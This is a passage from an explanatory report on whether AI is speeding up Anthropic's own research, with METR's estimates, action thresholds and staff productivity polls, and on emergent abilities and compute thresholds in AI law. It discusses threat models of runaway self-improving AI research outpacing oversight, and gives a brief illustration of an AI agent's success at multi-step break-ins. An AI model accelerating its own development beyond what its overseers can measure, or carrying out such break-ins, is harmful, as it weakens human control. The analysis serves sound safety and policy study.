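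The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three internal models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

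METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval, which is reasonable because the interval can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

The investigators, who had Anthropic's compute figures, are confident that training compute doesn't explain the change. Compute was also growing in the earlier period, so it could have made progress speed up only if its own growth had sped up.

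The remaining causes include AI, additional staff and better human ideas. Infobae reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR did not get this number from an experiment. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, describe AI's role as the researchers' guess. Interviews and surveys were consistent with that guess, but METR thinks other causes also played a large part in late 2025. Employees told the investigators that AI mainly assisted human researchers and seldom contributed fully autonomously.

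Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defends the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other companies go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the public has to take the 80 percent figure on trust. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that people must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

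According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. The investigators saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and they aren't confident in it.

Even with full access, the index would have limits. It consists largely of well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than models' ability to do work with unclear goals. The speed-up may also look large because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Compared with an earlier rate 20 percent higher, for example, the ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. However, METR notes that some growth rates have risen further recently,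 and that the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

### Choosing where the trend breaks

A ratio of new progress to old also depends on when the new period starts. On Anthropic's index, progress leading up to Claude Mythos Preview was either 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast as the old trend, depending on the break point. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.6.

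A rough calculation shows why the two answers differ so much. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line. The table spreads those extra points over different periods, assuming the company was exactly on the line when each period began.

| Faster progress began | Gain expected from the old trend | Actual gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
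| 2 months before | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 months before | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 months before | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the short period. That choice is hard to justify from one model, because companies release models at irregular intervals and work that went into Mythos Preview may have begun well before Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so a single jump may come from a good human idea, without any change in the research loop.

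Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line, so the methods behind the jump had not improved every new model equally. This isn't evidence that progress at the frontier had slowed, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview. METR's estimate is more persuasive than a calculation from Mythos Preview alone because it includes several later models.

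Other breaks have nothing to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI analysed four measures of progress across the industry and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This suggests that a new kind of model caused the acceleration, though several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well. Epoch AI concludes that it can't give a precise growth rate.

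### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes an action threshold for automated research, which is crossed when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A doubling that came from hiring would not count, nor would one that lasted only a month.

Anthropic had to judge several times during 2026 whether it had reached this point, and METR questioned its evidence from the start. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models as very low, based partly on an internal survey about use of the model. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of rapid acceleration before research was fully automated. METR still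 agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, models were scoring close to full marks on Anthropic's best task-based tests.

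In September, Anthropic published a system card, or safety document, with Claude Opus 5.5. In it, the company put the speed-up in AI research at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and judged that the threshold had not been reached.

Two months later, METR's outside *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company, finding it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But they thought the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, saying that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold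 for "dramatic acceleration".

The public figures make it plausible that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, which is the threshold, but they don't support a stronger conclusion. Suppose that progress ran at 1 unit a year before October 2025 and now runs at 1.9, and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.18, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. If that help had made the earlier pace 20 percent faster, the present pace without any AI would be about 1.0, and AI would be multiplying it by nearly 1.9. A slightly higher estimate of the total speed-up would then bring the multiple to 2.

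METR gave its verdict nearly four months after 15 July, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models in that time. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight did before. If it takes that long to establish that a company has crossed an action threshold, the threshold must be set well below the point of danger to be useful. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy.

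### What staff report

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

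Even a small amount of slow work can greatly reduce the overall speedup. An employee who does nine tenths of a job 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old speed, finishes the job only 5.7 times as fast. Experiments also have to share the same computers. In the earlier example of a laboratory that can't easily replace computing power with labour (an elasticity of 0.5), twelve times as much labour raises total research effort by a factor of only about 1.85. The employees could therefore be right about their own speedup even though the company's progress has only doubled. They could also be exaggerating, and the polls can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

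Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even the fourfold gain that staff reported earlier, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate of R. Taken literally, that gain would mean AI helps as much as letting every technical employee fit four hours of meetings, thinking and coding into each hour, which the post calls very unlikely.

Counts of code don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could produce. In one simple model, research output depends equally on code and on everything else. If everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output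 by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. This assumption is a serious weakness because AI can easily write long code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Surveys that ask about the value of work produce lower figures than those that ask about speed. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said AI had made them three times as fast, at the median, but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These answers suggest steady growth in AI's usefulness, with no sign of an explosion. But they have the same problem as the Slack polls, because nobody observed what the respondents would have done without AI.

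### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported a share of 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

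The share of work that is automated is a poor measure of current speed. If Claude completed its 26 percent instantly and the remaining work took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up. The share could therefore rise for a long time with little visible effect before a few more points made a large difference. But six months of data from one company are a weak basis for predicting when that would happen, particularly if Claude took over the easiest work first.

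OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own, and the results are uneven.

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, when OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, their median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If the remaining 60 percent with agents get as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate also relies on self-reports, but it is based on what researchers would trade for the agents, and it is far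 below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to challenge forecasts of imminent runaway AI progress. He finds that the length of task agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly on real work at OpenAI between June and October than forecasters had projected from test results.

He is right that tests exaggerate what agents can do unaided in a real laboratory. METR had estimated that Mythos Preview could complete test tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, while OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks several months later. But the same data show that by October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.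 An 80 percent standard can hide such gains, because a rise from 23 to 46 percent still falls short of it.

A third kind of evidence comes from research that agents do by themselves. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the task in a public volunteer contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1 percent gain in speed. METR let each AI model spend up to $10,000 per run and looked for the budget at which people and AI would achieve the same improvement. This budget is called the "expenditure horizon", and below it the AI is cheaper.

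The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved training speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. People had already made the training more than twenty times faster, so the models were looking for improvements that a determined group of humans had missed. The contest is therefore a demanding test, and a fairly good way to see what happens to automated research once the easy gains are gone. But the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and stronger models have since come out.

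### Tests that stop measuring

An acceleration could also go unnoticed because the tests no longer contain enough hard questions. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR called values above 16 hours unreliable because its collection had too few tasks of that length. Forecasting AI Futures converted the Mythos Preview jump into a horizon of about 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6, but METR could not use its tasks to confirm or refute this estimate.

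In an update of 20 November, METR added tests with tasks that would take people much longer and others that have no single correct answer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

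Weak judgement in AI systems may slow the research loop, because it lowers the share of AI's help that reaches the next system (χ in Burtsev's model). But judgement is harder to grade, so a failure on these tasks partly reflects the graders' opinions. Using the tasks to detect acceleration will require the same graders, or at least the same grading standards, from year to year.

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and doesn't depend on exam questions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to publish their models' perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards, and OpenAI has released its own figures.

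Perplexity's main fault is that it doesn't capture gains from the later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from those later stages. A regulator watching only this number would have missed the rise of reasoning models. Companies also divide text into different units and use different test texts, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity has improved greatly since GPT-5.2, so it may be useful alongside other measures.

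### Reporting and limiting the pace

In September 2026, a paper by 22 researchers proposed that companies report how fast their AI systems improve, and proposed limits on that rate. OpenAI also argues that the law should require laboratories to track and publish indicators of AI speeding up its own development. Limiting the rate of improvement would address this feedback loop more directly than limiting training compute, since METR found that compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration.

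A limit on the rate of improvement would be much harder to enforce, though. If a rule allowed companies to improve their models at no more than twice the rate of 2024 and 2025, nobody could say whether Anthropic was complying, because the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The company could also lower the measured rate by choosing a different index or leaving out unreleased models. A numerical limit wouldn't mean much until there was reporting based on fixed tests, a fixed baseline and access to internal models.

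### From acceleration to R

A doubling of the pace of research doesn't show whether the feedback loop has crossed its runaway threshold. If a company's staff and computing power grow steadily and R is below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − R) times what it would be without feedback, as the neutron count does in a subcritical pile.

An R of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of progress without starting a runaway. A rise in R from 0.2 to 0.58 would make progress 1.9 times as fast, matching METR's central estimate for Anthropic. But a loop with R above 1 could also double the pace on its way to much faster growth, and one year of data on a noisy index can't distinguish the two cases. Further acceleration wouldn't by itself show that R is above 1, since a rise from 0.58 to 0.7 would eventually increase the pace by another 40 percent.

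If a company below the threshold stopped adding staff and computing power, its progress would gradually slow as research became harder. A company above the threshold would continue to accelerate. METR measured Anthropic's progress while people, computers and AI were all contributing to it, so METR observed an acceleration but did not measure R.

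## Training compute and the sudden appearance of abilities

Most laws that set a threshold for AI define it by training compute, but METR found that training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. A compute threshold would work best if dangerous abilities arrived at a particular size of training run. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, but researchers dispute how many of these jumps are real, and the same ability has appeared in models of very different sizes.

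### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper gives dozens of examples from published tests. Typically, models did no better than guessing over a wide range of training compute, and then scores rose well above chance. The table gives the training compute at which some of these abilities appeared.

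| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Beating chance on MMLU, the broad exam | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These amounts differ by a factor of nearly 30,000, and none exceeds a quarter of the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. So there was no single size at which models of that period became much more able.

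The same ability also appeared at different scales in different models. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much training compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and a better design may explain this. Following written instructions at first seemed to require 68 billion weights, but another team soon achieved similar behavior with 11 billion.

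Experts also misjudged what more compute would do. When GPT-3 failed the test of word meanings, its developers suspected its design was the cause and proposed a different one. PaLM later passed with much the same design and about eight times the training compute.

### The scoring dispute

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰.

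| Success on each step | Success on all ten | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If a task requires ten correct steps, raising the success rate on each step from 80 to 95 percent, an increase of less than a fifth, raises success on the whole task more than fivefold. Someone who counted wrong steps would see steady improvement throughout. A test can also be too short to detect weak performance. A model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time would most likely score zero on a test of 200 such tasks, and an observer might conclude that it had no ability.

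Schaeffer and colleagues express this in terms of a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). They assume that the loss ℓ falls as a power of the model's size. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting L tokens right is e^(−Lℓ). For a ten-token answer to be right half the time, the loss has to be a tenth of the loss at which a single token is right half the time. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, that requires a model about 2,100 times as large. The score for the long answer stays near zero for most of that range and then rises sharply.

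"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) argues that abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how tests are scored. When GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition were scored by the number of wrong digits, instead of getting credit only for perfect answers, they improved smoothly with size. Under the strict scoring, even the smallest models scored above chance when tested on many more questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. A strict enough rule also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks.

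Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the work could perhaps end the concern that larger models will unpredictably gain abilities, but other scientists told Quanta Magazine that it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks the loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat, though they could not use the loss to predict the size at which the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in a test score is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model, but not that the rise is unimportant.

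### Why the jump can matter anyway

In many real tasks, a near miss also counts as a failure. If a break-in requires ten steps, an attacker who completes only nine gets nothing. A small improvement at each step can therefore greatly raise the overall success rate. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 80 to 99 percent, its break-ins succeed nine times in ten instead of one time in nine.

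Whether this matters depends on what happens after a failure. If the agent that succeeds 11 percent of the time can make 20 attempts without consequences, it has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which makes it nearly as dangerous as the better agent with one attempt. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the difference between the two agents is much larger. The same improvement can therefore cross a capability threshold in one setting and make little difference in another.

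*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete unaided, even while progress on short questions appears to be slowing down. If steps are independent, a model that gets 80 percent of them right can complete a task of about three steps half the time. At 90 percent the length is about seven steps, at 99 percent about 69, and at 99.9 percent about 690. Real models don't fit this calculation exactly, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

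A skill that improves smoothly helps a forecaster only if the forecaster knows the steps in the task and can measure success on them precisely. If the estimated success rate is 95 percent per step, give or take 2 points, the success rate for the ten-step task could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. For a 50-step task, it could be from 3 to 22 percent. The number of steps may be unknown for a harmful task that nobody has yet carried out with AI.

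### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Since 2023, researchers have found jumps in ability that remain under finer scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of copies of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines their starting weights and the order of the training data. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The two groups remained when the team used a continuous measure of error.

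As the models grew, the share of copies that succeeded rose gradually. But a researcher who trained only one copy at each size could see a sudden jump if a copy happened to fail at one size and the next size's copy succeeded. No copy with fewer than three layers succeeded, so there was also a real minimum size. A majority of copies succeeded only among considerably larger models, so the size at which an ability usually appears can be well above the minimum.

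Zhao and colleagues got a similar result with MMLU. They reset the final part of a model with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times from different random starts. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the training data, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent all of them did about as well as guessing or better. This is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because the successful copies had mainly learned to answer in the required format.

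Companies can rarely afford to train a large model more than once. If each run at a given size has a 20 percent chance of producing some ability, there is about a 50 percent chance that none of three runs will produce it. A company could then conclude that models of that size are safe, even though another run with the same data and training compute might produce a model with the ability.

It is unclear how common real jumps are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved predictably as the loss fell. On some of the other 28, the models got worse, and on others their scores rose and fell or showed no trend, so not all 28 are sudden abilities. The trend could also depend on the details of the experiment. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed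 a clean line in another's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen measures reduce such irregularities but don't eliminate them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends further checks before anyone claims that an ability is emergent: varying the prompts, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking inside the model for progress that precedes the jump. Few of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have been through all of these checks.

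Loss may be a better guide than compute to when an ability will appear. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous scoring rules. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. A more efficient training method reaches the required loss with less compute, which would explain why abilities keep appearing in smaller and smaller models. But companies change their data from one model to the next, and loss doesn't measure what models gain in the later stages of training.

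Developers can also try to make an ability appear earlier by giving smaller models extra training on a task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that the more examples these models get, the lower the level of general skill at which the ability appears. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to a handful of examples to estimate when ordinary models would acquire the ability. In the best cases, they could forecast it for models with up to four times as much training compute. That is useful for a developer who scales up gradually, but it is far less than the hundredfold increase in size between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

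### Sudden changes during training

Abilities can also appear abruptly within a single training run. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained small models on simple algorithms, such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. Performance stayed flat for a long time and then quickly became almost perfect. During the flat period, the models tended to repeat the same token, as large language models also do early in training.

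In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), models learned skills in the same order whatever their random seed. They first learned where to put equals signs and commas, then how to copy facts they had just seen. Some skills appeared suddenly, and later ones more gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a model that made more errors just before it improved abruptly. So a developer who stops a run because the model has got worse may stop just before a new ability appears.

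In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to turn such signs into forecasts with a known error rate. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, and predicted when each would learn to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in its input. To do this, a model first needs an internal component that looks back one token. This component appeared about 975 training steps before the skill, or roughly 15 percent of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

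Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to 20 new models, ten with a different design and ten trained on a different artificial language. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. But when models were trained on a third language, where looking back one token was useful for another reason, the rule gave false alarms for all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the skill. Requiring a second sign, in the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms.

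This is better evidence than a warning sign chosen after the fact, because Howe published the rule before the data existed and included models in which the skill could not appear. But one person did the work, on very small models. It also relies on knowing which component the skill needs, and nobody knows of such a component for helping someone make a weapon.

### Compute thresholds in law

None of this research identifies an amount of training compute at which models become dangerous, but legislators had to choose a number. The table lists the main rules that use a compute threshold.

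| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
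| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

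The European figure was meant to cover the most advanced models of 2023, such as GPT-4. The US order set its main figure above any model then known, so it would apply to the next generation. California and New York adopted that figure, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as a standard for extra scrutiny. Each figure therefore reflects the size of the largest models at the time it was set.

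The US order also covered computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a reporting requirement for clusters with fast internal connections and a speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than 12 days.

Some treaty proposals would go further and ban training above a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares such proposals. The strictest, by Scher, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and later modifications that use more than 10²³ FLOP. It also requires monitoring or licensing for training from 10²² FLOP and for any group of more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

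Two other proposals set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and also limit the speed of a cluster, which gives inspectors time to find a secret run. A forbidden run would take more than three years at Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ operations per second, and less than four months at Aguirre's, which is ten times higher.

### The case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Ability tends to rise with training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Large runs are expensive and need many chips, which makes them hard to hide and relatively easy to check. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

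Training a standard model takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. Meta knew the number of weights and tokens before training began, but it could test the finished model's abilities only afterwards.

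*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that capability tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, while a compute threshold applies whatever the danger is. The threshold also spares small developers. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its top speed and costs $2 an hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $140 million, which few companies can spend on one model.

Training compute is easy to check in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the existing rules rely on companies' own reports and that no government has an independent technical means of confirming the figures. A company could also split its training across several sites or legal entities. Heim and Koessler are probably right that a run of this size is hard to hide, but no independent audit has tested their claim that compute is hard to fake.

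### The case against

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that compute is a weak and changing guide to risk. She notes that the Falcon model with 180 billion weights did worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. By the formula above, the Llama model used about a fifth as much training compute. She adds that developers can improve a model after its main training and get better answers by letting it compute for longer when people use it.

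Her example shows that compute is a poor way to rank two particular models, but a filter can still be useful if it makes some errors. The bigger concern is that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, which later developments have made easier in several ways.

More efficient training reduces the compute needed to reach a given ability. If that compute falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that required 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2023 would require about 4 × 10²³ by mid-2026. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o by DeepSeek's own tests. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

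Distillation, which means training a model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one, takes even less compute. Training a model with 32 billion weights on 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The developer still needs a base model to train, and the result may be weaker than the stronger model outside the subjects it copied. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also applied to some models distilled from ones it covered, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

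Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 60 independent attempts give about a 95 percent chance of finding one, without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on the computation a model uses when it runs. It adds that exemptions in the EU's AI Act for models used only inside a company widen this gap. Such models could still contribute to an AI research loop.

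Even among models from the same company, more training compute has not reliably meant a more capable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by spending on the later stages of training than by enlarging the first stage. Both models were probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, but a threshold set between them would have missed GPT-5, the stronger model, while covering GPT-4.5. Epoch expected the decline in compute to be temporary, since companies would scale up the later stages too.

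These developments support Hooker's criticism of compute as a measure of risk, but only partly undermine Heim and Koessler's more modest proposal. The most advanced models still tend to come from companies with very large amounts of computing power, so a low threshold remains a practical way to decide which models to examine first. But a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe, and a treaty that relied only on a compute limit would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient.

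*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects more generally that most risks vary continuously, while any legal threshold divides developers into those that have a duty and those that don't. It accepts thresholds as a compromise between what legislators care about and what they can measure.

### Revenue thresholds and the 2026 revisions

Another option is to regulate companies by size. Revenue is easy to audit, and a company can't lower it by training more efficiently or copying a competitor's model. A rule that applies to a whole company can also cover several models, including those the company uses only internally.

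But revenue does not measure danger. A company funded by investors could build a very capable model before it sold anything. California's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company may not face the stricter duties until months after it passes $500 million. A group that steals or downloads a model may have no revenue.

California and New York use revenue to narrow the group of developers that meet the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a dangerous model would be outside both laws if its largest model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. New York's 2026 amendments brought its law closer to California's by replacing a test of $100 million in training compute spending with the $500 million revenue test.

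The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and other experts also supported revising it and letting companies rebut the presumption of risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The amendments that took effect in July gave companies more time to meet other parts of the act but did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.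 In September, *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is hard to update a compute threshold without first deciding what it is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the European threshold would have had to rise 64-fold in three years, to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to cover only the largest models, as it did in 2023. That increase makes sense if the main concern is abilities that nobody has seen before. If models like GPT-4 were already dangerous enough to need special rules, it makes more sense to keep covering every model as capable as those of 2023, and the threshold would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

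## Tests of dangerous abilities and the limits set on them

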